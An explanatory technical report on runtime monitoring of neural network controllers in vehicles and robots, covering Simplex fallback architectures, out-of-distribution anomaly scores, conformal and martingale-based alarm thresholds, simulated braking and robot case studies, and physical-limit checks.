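# Runtime monitoring of neural network controllers: training-distribution checks and state bounds

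## What does a runtime monitor of a learned controller do?

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. This report covers monitors for cars, aircraft and robots with a learned controller, in which a trained neural network computes the command or the position estimate on which the command depends. Tests before deployment cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and a network that passes them all can still behave badly in a new situation. So engineers add a monitor and connect its alarm to a fallback, a simpler and trusted action or controller that takes over, which in a car may be just firm braking.

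### The feedback loop

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car ahead, is a simple example. Lan, Zhan and colleagues simulated a version in which a neural network computes the command in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024). Every tenth of a second, the network receives five numbers: the speed the driver has set, the time gap to keep, the measured distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the car's own speed. It returns an acceleration command. The engine and brakes (the actuators) carry out the command, the car speeds up or slows down, and the sensors take new readings for the next round. Control engineers call the car the plant, meaning the physical system under control. When the gap is long enough, the controller targets the driver's chosen speed. Otherwise it targets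 a gap of ten metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 38 metres at 20 metres per second.

The state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the plant will move. In this model, it consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The measurement is the sensor output, which consists of the car's own position and speed, the gap between the cars and their speed difference, all slightly noisy. It does not include either car's acceleration.

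Errors in a loop like this can compound. If the network brakes a little late, the gap shrinks, and the next reading may be one that was rare or absent in training, so the next command may be worse.

In other vehicles, the network does not issue commands. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from Collins Aerospace, describes a taxiing aircraft whose network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and a separate steering control acts on that estimate. Because the position has a true value, a monitor can compare the network's estimate with a second one from another sensor, such as GPS. A command is harder to check this way, since several different accelerations may all be acceptable at a given moment. However, a network that turns a few numbers into a command is much easier to analyse than one that processes images. According to *From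 Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), controllers that receive a state estimate as input usually have only a few layers and are relatively straightforward to verify.

### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor decides whether a high-performance controller that is not fully verified or a simple safe controller drives the plant. Its inventors wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In the later Neural Simplex of Phan and colleagues, summarised in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a neural network replaces the high-performance controller and a verified controller serves as the fallback. More recently, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea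 to perception, where the network estimates the surroundings.

Engineers call the wider practice runtime assurance. A mechanism between the controller and the plant passes commands through while they are safe and replaces or modifies them when they are not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case from May 2016, in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot, but the mechanism works the same way for a learned controller because it depends on where the aircraft is heading and what the fallback can do about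 it.

Engineers therefore need not repeat the safety verification each time they retrain the network. The fallback can also be crude. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not offer equivalent functions. For example, a fallback that can only brake the car may be good enough.

Aviation has a standard for runtime monitoring, ASTM F3269, which covers how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". Cofer takes this term to mean the learned component. He says the aim is a standard good enough for the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept that, with such monitors in place, the operator may keep changing the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. The standard also allows several recovery functions side by side, such as separate ones for other aircraft, terrain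 and no-fly zones. An aircraft can be about to cross two of these boundaries at once, and Hobbs and colleagues say the best design for that case is still being actively researched.

The weak spot of this scheme is that it may not be possible to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network, which Cofer's own slide lists as a potential problem. It is probably possible for keeping an aircraft on a runway, but much less clear for a car in city traffic, where a sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

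### How far proof before deployment has come

Cofer justified runtime assurance partly by saying that engineers could not "yet" rely on formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about the software. That claim is now six years old and needs checking.

Proofs about the network alone have advanced a good deal. In an annual competition, software tools try to prove or refute statements about a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, including a new one on adaptive cruise control, but they still wrote that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

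The largest network in the 2026 set has 138 million parameters, but it classifies photographs, and the statements about it concern altered pixels in particular pictures. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. One benchmark uses a camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft, but the network under test includes an image generator in front of the controller, so the tools handle four numbers instead of a picture. A proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk.

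A complete proof about the network doesn't establish where the car will end up, because that depends on the whole control loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool that analyzes the whole loop by computing sets that contain every state the system can reach over a fixed number of time steps. The paper compares it with five other tools on twelve standard problems. The new tool certified the car-following problem in half a second, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. None of the six produced a certificate for a quadrotor drone or a docking spacecraft, which does not mean that those systems are unsafe. The paper calls scalability "the central obstacle".

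A small car-following network can now be verified, so the case for monitoring one has to rest on the limits of the proof, which holds only for the equations, starting states and disturbances that the engineers wrote down. Akinwande and colleagues include a bounded disturbance at every step, so Lan and colleagues' claim that offline analysis cannot account for disturbances and noise seems too strong. But an offline proof cannot show that a particular car's radar has drifted out of calibration since its last service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes the broader point that designers may not fully know the deployment environment, and that both the environment and the system change over the years of use.

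### Four places for a monitor

According to Cofer's slides, a monitor can collect evidence from the network's inputs, internal state, and outputs, and from the state of the system as a whole.

A monitor on the controller's inputs tries to detect when they fall in regions where the network performs poorly or lacks robustness. Nobody can list all such regions, so monitors commonly compare each input with the training distribution instead, which is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training data came. They usually do this with an anomaly score that rises as the input becomes less similar to the training data. An input unlike those the training distribution produces is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

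Hodge and colleagues give three examples with a traffic-sign detector that show the limits of such a comparison, and they count all three as OOD in a broad sense. In the first, a car designed for Europe encounters a Chinese sign, which is outside its design conditions. In the second, the sign is European and within those conditions, but it is rare and the training set held too few pictures of it. In the third, the training set included the sign, but the network failed to learn it. A check against the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two signs, but there is no obvious reason it would flag the third.

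A monitor can also watch the network's internal activity for patterns of neuron activation that accompany poor performance, low confidence or, in Cofer's word, "surprise". Such a monitor needs access to the network's internals and gives up one of the advantages of Simplex. Retraining the network changes these patterns, so engineers must rebuild the monitor too. A check against training data has the same problem to a lesser degree.

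Outputs are easier to check. A monitor can reject an acceleration command beyond what the car should ever attempt, or a position estimate that jumps several metres between two camera frames. Cofer mentions checking outputs against fixed bounds, against properties that should always hold, and against one another.

Finally, the monitor checks the state of the plant against the safety requirement itself, for example that the aircraft is on the runway, the drone is inside its permitted area, or the gap to the car ahead is long enough. A physical-limit check tests whether a measured or predicted quantity stays within a fixed bound of this kind.

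One of the two families of monitor combines training-distribution checks, on the network's inputs and sometimes its internal activity, with physical-limit checks on the plant. The other uses interval observers, algorithms that compute a lower and an upper bound on each state variable from a model and the measurements. Interval observers mainly monitor the plant's state, but Lan and colleagues also use the bounds to test the network's output, by comparing the actual command with the range of commands the network could have produced. That method does not refer to the training data.

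A runtime monitor receives measurements of the state, and some of them may be wrong. The usual Simplex diagram leaves this problem out because it shows the state going straight into the monitor. To guard against such errors, the F-16 system must not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a fault in the navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

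### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A fault is a departure of a sensor, actuator or other component from its specified behaviour. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the system is in no danger and has no fault, and a missed detection is a danger or fault that raises no alarm. An OOD check that correctly flags an unfamiliar image therefore raises a false alarm if the car is driving safely and has no fault.

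How many false alarms and missed hazards a system can tolerate depends on the consequences of each. Elevator designers accept false alarms because a door that reopens for nobody is a small annoyance, while a door that closes on a person is more serious. Fighter pilots are less willing to accept them. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, which would stop it from preventing any collisions. Its designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. To determine which pull-ups were needless, they ran a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground from various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began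 with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

That figure shows why detection delay, the time between the start of a danger or fault and the alarm, should be considered alongside the two error rates. An alarm is useful only if it comes while the fallback still works. If a monitor waits until 1.5 seconds remain, a two-second delay makes its alarm too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A check for contact with the wall would pass the car, but no fallback could save it.

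### Statistical guarantees and sound bounds

Designers can make two kinds of promise about a monitor. One is a statistical guarantee, for example that the monitor misses at most one dangerous moment in a hundred on drives from the same distribution as the calibration drives. The other is a sound bound, for example that the car's true speed lies between two given numbers at every time step, provided the starting state lies in the stated range and every disturbance and sensor error stays within its stated limit.

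A statistical guarantee describes an average over many drives, so the one miss it allows could happen when the consequences are worst. It also stops holding when conditions move away from the calibration data, which is a drawback for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. However, it requires less analysis and works with larger networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool in the 2026 verification competition with a statistical mode that scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

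The sound statement covers every case that meets its conditions, including the worst one. But someone has to specify those conditions correctly, and bounds that hold in the worst case can be wide. If the whole interval lies within the safe range, the state is safe. If part of it lies outside, Lan and colleagues treat safety as undefined, because either the car is in danger or the interval is too wide to tell. An alarm at that point can be false. When a monitor uses the bounds to detect faults, a reading outside its computed range proves that some assumption has failed, perhaps because a sensor is faulty, but a faulty reading inside the range raises no alarm.

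## How does a monitor measure departure from the training data?

Engineers have only a finite set of samples from the training distribution, so they cannot compare an input with the distribution directly. They have to build an anomaly score from those samples and decide how high a score justifies an alarm.

Designers often want a monitor to catch covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Hodge and colleagues list causes including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. Rain, for example, changes the image a network uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead, but not the distance itself.

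### Distance to the training examples

A monitor can measure the distance from a new input to the training inputs. For images, the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, because moving the camera a few centimetres changes most of the pixels. Engineers therefore often pass the image through the network and compare its feature vector, the list of numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces, with those of the training images.

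The Mahalanobis distance allows for how widely the training data spread in each direction. At design time, engineers run the training inputs through the network and compute the mean μ of the feature vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. At run time, the monitor takes the feature vector x of the new input and computes

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

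*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) applies this version to a controller's state readings. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. With a single feature and λ = 0, the score is the square of the number of standard deviations from the training mean. For example, if the training mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 scores 9. With several features, the score can also flag a rare combination of ordinary values, such as a high speed with a short gap.

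The monitor stores only the mean μ and covariance Σ, so the check takes little memory and computation. But the check treats the training data as one roughly elliptical cloud. If half the training drives took place at noon and half at night, the mean may fall near dusk, and a dusk image could get a low score despite being unlike anything in the training set.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. It is the average distance from x to the k closest training examples:

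s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest xᵢ.

Storing the examples is almost the only work at design time, but the monitor has to search them at run time. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, called storing the training set infeasible for real systems. That is a fair objection for raw images but less convincing for features. Their training set had 8,160 images, and one layer of their network had 50 neurons, so that layer's feature vectors would fill less than two megabytes, though a fleet's training set would be far larger.

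Cai and Koutsoukos instead used deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a separate network φ to map every training image close to one fixed point c. The score for an input x is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖², so the monitor doesn't need the training images at run time.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the input from that list. Engineers train the pair on the controller's training inputs, without labels, to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original. At run time, the monitor passes each new input through both networks and measures the error:

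s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

An autoencoder that has learned to compress only familiar inputs should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Mittag and colleagues warn that a capable autoencoder can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs with little error, so the monitor can miss them. A nearly blank picture of thick fog may be one such input. The error also counts every pixel, whether or not it matters for driving, so a harmless roadside object can raise the error and cause a false alarm.

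A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single list of numbers. The monitor can draw several lists from that distribution, rebuild an image from each, and so get several scores for one frame.

### Patterns of active neurons

In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. For any input, engineers can therefore write down a pattern of ones and zeros that records which neurons in a chosen layer are active. At design time, they run the training set through the network and store the set B of patterns that occur. At run time, the monitor computes the pattern b(x) of the new input and counts the neurons that differ from the closest stored pattern:

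s(x) = min over b in B of Σⱼ |bⱼ(x) − bⱼ|.

A score of zero means the pattern occurred in training. The strictest monitor raises an alarm at a score of one, but this is rarely practical. A layer of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, and 8,160 training images can produce at most 8,160 of them, so many harmless inputs will produce new ones. Designers can instead allow a few neurons to differ or monitor only some of the layer's neurons.

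The on/off pattern also does not record how strongly each neuron responds, so an input can move a long way from the training data without switching any neuron on or off. Box monitors store the lowest and highest output of each neuron over the training set and raise an alarm if a new output falls outside its range. However, a single box does not record which outputs occurred together. If two neurons are both high but within their ranges, the monitor raises no alarm, even if they were never high together in training. Engineers can recover some of this information by grouping similar training inputs and storing a box for each group.

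In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) class box monitors as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. They also point to pattern monitors whose designers instead tested whether they catch the network's errors. A monitor can be good at detecting OOD inputs but bad at catching errors, or the reverse.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

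Engineers can also train M networks for the same task, each on a different random resample of the training data. At run time, all of them process the input, and the score is the variance of their outputs around the average output f̄(x):

s(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖².

The networks should give similar answers where there were plenty of training examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Suppose five networks command accelerations of −1.0, −1.1, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.0 metres per second squared, which have a variance of 0.004. On an input unlike the training data, they might command −3, 0, −1, 1 and −2, which have the same average but a variance of 2.

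Using M networks requires M rounds of training and M computations per frame. Because their training data overlap, the networks can also give the same wrong answer. They may also disagree when two quite different actions would both be safe.

The networks in an ensemble can predict the plant's next state instead of the command. One step later, the monitor can compare the predictions with the actual state. This prediction-error score can reveal weak brakes even when each speed reading looks normal by itself.

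### Which score works best?

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a learned controller for a simulated lunar lander, whose state consists of eight numbers. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs, then tested them on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 runs for each kind. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the anomaly was introduced at step 166. They judged each detector by the probability that it scores a moment after the anomaly higher than the same moment in an anomaly-free run. This probability is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

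Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.65, the autoencoder 0.71 and ensemble disagreement 0.72. The prediction-error score did best, at 0.87. A detector that uses statistics over a window of recent steps, such as averages and slopes, came second at 0.84. The test did not include an activation-pattern monitor, and it covered one simulated vehicle, so the ranking may not carry over to other vehicles.

The failures are probably more informative than the ranking. When the researchers delayed the sensor readings by up to ten steps, the best detector reached only 0.70. A delayed reading is an ordinary reading that arrives late, so a score computed from one reading at a time cannot detect the delay.

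The prediction-error score, the best in the test, also gave very late alarms, on average 272 steps after the fault, when only 334 steps remained in the run. It was a poor monitor because its alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and most anomalous scores stayed below that for a long time.

### From a score to a p-value

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold without knowing how the scores are distributed. Engineers set aside n normal inputs that they didn't use to fit the score, called the calibration set, and compute their scores. At run time, the monitor converts the score of a new input into a p-value:

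p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1).

If exactly one of 99 calibration scores is at least as large as the new score, then p = (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. The monitor flags the input if p is at or below a chosen level.

The new score brings the total to 100. If the new input is another normal input, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. A p-value of 0.02 or less requires one of the top two places, so the probability of such a p-value for a normal input is at most 2%.

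The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the new input itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out, which gives 1/99 in the same example. The difference matters when no calibration score is as large as the new input's. Their formula then gives a p-value of zero, which 99 examples can't justify, while the version above gives 0.01, the lowest p-value it can produce with 99 examples. A monitor that uses this version with the same calibration set and a level of 0.005 would therefore never raise an alarm.

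The 2% concerns only normal inputs, so it holds for any score, even a useless one, and doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) accepts this limitation because labelled examples of unfamiliar situations are not available for calibration. Engineers who have examples of dangerous runs can calibrate on those instead and use the same arithmetic to limit missed detections.

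### Why successive frames break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the frames of a single drive are not, because each frame closely resembles the one before, which makes the original order more probable than most shuffled orders.

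In an example from Cai and Koutsoukos, a car driving in familiar weather passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The p-values fell while the sign was in view and recovered afterwards. Because these frames all showed the same sign, together they amounted to only one piece of evidence that something was wrong.

Dependence between frames also makes the calibration set less informative. Two thousand frames from 20 drives cover only 20 combinations of road, weather and light, so a rate that is right on average over many drives can be close to zero on most of them and close to 100% on a few.

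Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, say that time series and OOD data both violate exchangeability. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its own error level during operation:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, δₜ is the level in use at step t, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives a wider range. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one prediction in 20 misses. The long-run miss rate approaches δ for any sequence of data, but misses can still come in clusters. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A monitor that predicts the car's position can get it by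 measuring where the car ends up, but no later measurement shows whether a frame was out-of-distribution.

### Adding up evidence over frames

Testing each frame separately at a 2% level produces far too many false flags, even when the frames are exchangeable. At 20 frames per second, the monitor would raise one every two and a half seconds on average. A stricter level would miss weak signs of departure that persist across frames, so the monitor needs a way to combine many p-values.

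One solution treats the monitor as a gambler. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies this at every frame by a factor that is large when the p-value is small and below 1 when it is not. On normal frames the factor must average at most 1, so that the gambler cannot expect to profit. Cai and Koutsoukos use the factor

a · p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1.

For normal frames, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 (almost exactly if the calibration set is large), and this factor integrates to exactly 1 over that range. With a = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 0.71, and a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 3.54. Since nobody knows the best a in advance, Cai and Koutsoukos average the wealth over all values of a, which keeps the game fair.

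A gambler's wealth in a fair game is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet, given everything so far, equals its current value. If the bets are fair or unfavorable, the wealth is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that this wealth ever reaches a given multiple of its starting value, and the alarm threshold follows from that bound.

Suppose the monitor alarms when the wealth first reaches c. Let it stop betting at that moment, or at frame T if the wealth has not reached c by then. Stopping early cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. In the cases with an alarm, the final wealth is at least c, and in the other cases it is at least 0. Therefore

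c × P(alarm by frame T) ≤ expected final wealth ≤ 1,

and the probability of an alarm is at most 1/c. This is true for every T, so it is true for a drive of any length. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, the engineer sets c = 1/α, which is 20 for 5% and 100 for 1%. In the example with a = 0.5, three successive p-values of 0.02 lift the wealth from 1 to 44 and cross the first threshold, and a fourth crosses the second. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses a wealth of 20 for all its monitors in tests on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, which corresponds to the 5% level.

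The derivation requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier frames. After a road sign has produced three low p-values, a fourth is likely, so the next bet is no longer fair. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that on time-correlated frames the wealth would keep growing even in familiar conditions. For their SVDD detector, they compute it only over a window of the last N frames, arguing that the frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise. That seems optimistic for a car at motorway speed, which travels about 13 metres in ten frames.

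A fixed calibration set causes a different error. By chance, its scores may be a little lower than normal scores in general, which makes p-values on normal frames slightly too small on average. A gambler who learns to bet on this bias keeps winning even when nothing is wrong. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on an earlier correction that charges a fee on each bet, in proportion to how far off the calibration set could plausibly be. In the simplest version of the fee, with 2,040 calibration scores and a 5% chance that the set is worse than assumed, the gambler gains only from p-values that differ from 0.5 by more than a margin of 0.03. With 99 scores, the margin grows to 0.14. Adding new frames to the calibration set as they arrive doesn't solve the problem, because after a change the strange frames enter the set and soon look normal.

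Long periods of normal operation are also a problem, because the gambler loses money during them. With a = 0.5, a hundred normal frames, or five seconds, typically shrink the wealth to about four billionths. It then takes about 18 successive p-values of 0.02 to reach 20, instead of three. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in the earlier method with the fee. The median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal samples.

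Their solution divides the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time. The gambler who starts right after the change has lost nothing before it. Since the shares add up to 1, Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time, and they prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better. In their tests on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, the detector was two to five times faster than earlier ones after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples. But the detector assumes independent scores, and none of the tests involved a vehicle.

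Engineers can also accept a weaker guarantee. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) seeks the shortest detection delay that keeps the mean time to a false alarm above a set minimum. A false alarm will still come eventually, but this may be the more sensible target for a car that drives for years. Ville's guarantee of at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm is stricter than any driver needs, and it lengthens detection delays.

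### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested these ideas on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Twenty times per second, a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. A second learned component computes the braking force from this distance and the moving car's speed. The moving car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour and should stop one to three metres short of the stopped car.

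The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100 that changes the picture but not tyre grip. The researchers trained the distance network on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20, and its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. They used the same images to train a VAE and an SVDD network as monitors, and another 2,040 images as the calibration set.

They then ran 200 simulations in which the rain grew gradually. The rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 of them and went above 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92, the rain passed 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the obstacle.

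The VAE monitor reconstructs each frame N times, computes a p-value for each reconstruction, and combines the p-values into a wealth Mₜ. It keeps a running sum of log Mₜ, subtracting a constant at every step so the sum doesn't drift upwards in familiar conditions, and keeps it from falling below zero. The SVDD monitor computes one p-value per frame and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the wealth over the last N frames passes a threshold. The researchers tried two settings for each N, and the table shows the setting with fewer false alarms, or the faster one if they tied.

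| Monitor | N | False alarms (108 runs) | Missed (92 runs) | Average delay | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

The delay starts when the rain passes 20. Since the rain increases slowly, the first frames after that hardly differ from the training images, so a delay of under a second is good. The SVDD monitor with N = 20 looks best. The VAE monitor with N = 20 is not usable as it stands, because it needs 75 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. The paper nevertheless describes the computing times as much smaller than the sampling period.

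The false-alarm figures are less impressive than they look. A typical run lasts about seven seconds, so 108 runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero alarms in 108 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run, or a false alarm as often as about every four minutes. The researchers also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 runs, which would make the results better than they would be on new runs.

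These thresholds are far higher than Ville's inequality would require, and they were not derived from it. The SVDD monitor with N = 10 raises an alarm when the logarithm of the wealth reaches 14. If this is the natural logarithm, the wealth is then about 1.2 million, whereas a threshold of 20 would be enough for a 5% false-alarm rate if the frames were independent. The gap may partly reflect a deliberate choice to have fewer false alarms, but dependence between frames probably explains much of it. The VAE monitor draws several samples from one frame, which doesn't remove the dependence. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the resulting p-values as independent, but a road sign that the VAE reconstructs badly raises all N scores at once.

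The simulation stopped at the alarm with no fallback, so the experiment cannot show how many crashes the monitor would have prevented. An alarm also counted as correct whenever the rain was above 20, even if the car was not in danger.

In a second test, a network computed the steering, throttle and brakes directly from camera images, and the researchers painted black lines on the road to mislead it. The car crashed in 69 of 105 runs. The monitors detected the lines in all 105, including the 36 without a crash. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020), added the network's prediction to the score, which had previously depended only on the image. It also tested the monitor on simulated emergency braking.

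### What a 2025 detector changed

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector for robots whose learned controller turns camera images into short sequences of movements. It scores something different from the braking monitor and is calibrated on different data.

FIPER computes its novelty score from the controller's own features instead of the raw image. It adds two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that engineers train to imitate the first on inputs from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

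A second score measures the uncertainty in the controller's choice of movement. For a given image, this kind of controller can generate many different movement sequences. FIPER draws a batch of them, sorts the movements into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when they are spread over many bins. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two tight groups of movements, which have high variance but low entropy. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high, so an unusual image causes no alarm if the entropy stays low.

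For calibration, FIPER treats a whole run as one example. Frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, because exchangeability now has to hold only between runs. The guarantee therefore limits the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run under familiar conditions. *SAFE* (2025) uses the same kind of calibration for robots that follow written instructions.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and provoked failures by changing conditions such as block size. With the threshold that gave the best overall score, FIPER flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. Its alarms in failed runs came, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum run time. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this threshold. With one that is covered, FIPER flagged 72% of failed runs and 16% of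 successful ones, and the average alarm came at 47% of the maximum run time.

Even 16% is above the limits of 1% to 10% that the researchers had set. This does not contradict the proof, since many of the successful runs took place under changed conditions, where the proof doesn't apply. The researchers also used the same runs to train and calibrate the novelty score, which violates a condition of the proof, although they report that this worked well in practice.

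Calibrating on whole runs takes much more data. With n successful runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Each real task had ten runs available, which cannot support a limit below about 9%. A 1% limit takes at least 99 successful runs. The braking monitor had 2,040 calibration images, which the researchers could collect from far fewer drives.

A detector can also raise alarms on successful runs when conditions differ from those used for calibration. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calibrated a similar detector on successful runs of a two-armed robot, then gave the robot a crumpled towel to fold, or a green towel when it had seen only white and grey ones. At times, most of the scores they tested raised alarms in nearly all the successful runs. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the engineers had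 to know those conditions in advance. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow and jerky and should perhaps have counted as failures.

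## How are physical limits checked while the system runs?

A physical-limit check needs no training data, and an unfamiliar image does not trigger an alarm as long as the vehicle stays within its limits. But engineers have to know those limits and have a measurement they can trust.

### Checks on the command

The simplest check is whether a command's size is within the permitted range. If it isn't, a monitor can reject the command or clamp it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value.

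*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software clamp tested on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet, rather than a neural network. The clamp kept the commanded load factor, the force the pilot feels in multiples of normal weight, between 0.2 and 4. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more, the software's command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by a fraction of a g.

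In the software's model of the aircraft, the load factor moves gradually towards the commanded value and never passes it. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way and overshot. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 of their test points as successes, which seems fair for such a small overshoot. But how well a command limit protects the state depends on how accurately the model predicts the state from the command. Engineers can allow for model error by setting the command limit slightly inside the real limit.

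A monitor can also limit how fast a command or an estimate changes. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves 25 centimetres between frames if the camera takes 20 pictures per second, so a three-metre jump in its estimated position from one frame to the next must be an error. An estimate that drifts by ten centimetres per second passes this check, although it is three metres off after half a minute.

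### Position and stopping point

The monitor should calculate where the aircraft would end up if it braked now. Checking only its current position would reveal the danger too late, as in the earlier example of a car two feet from a wall.

Suppose the aircraft is a distance p from the centreline, with an uncertainty of u, and its heading points outward at an angle θ. Its speed is v and its brakes slow it at a constant rate a. It stops after v²/(2a) metres, and if its heading does not change, the sideways part of that distance is v²/(2a) × sin θ. The monitor therefore requires

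p + u + (v² / 2a) × sin θ < w,

where w is the distance from the centreline to the edge.

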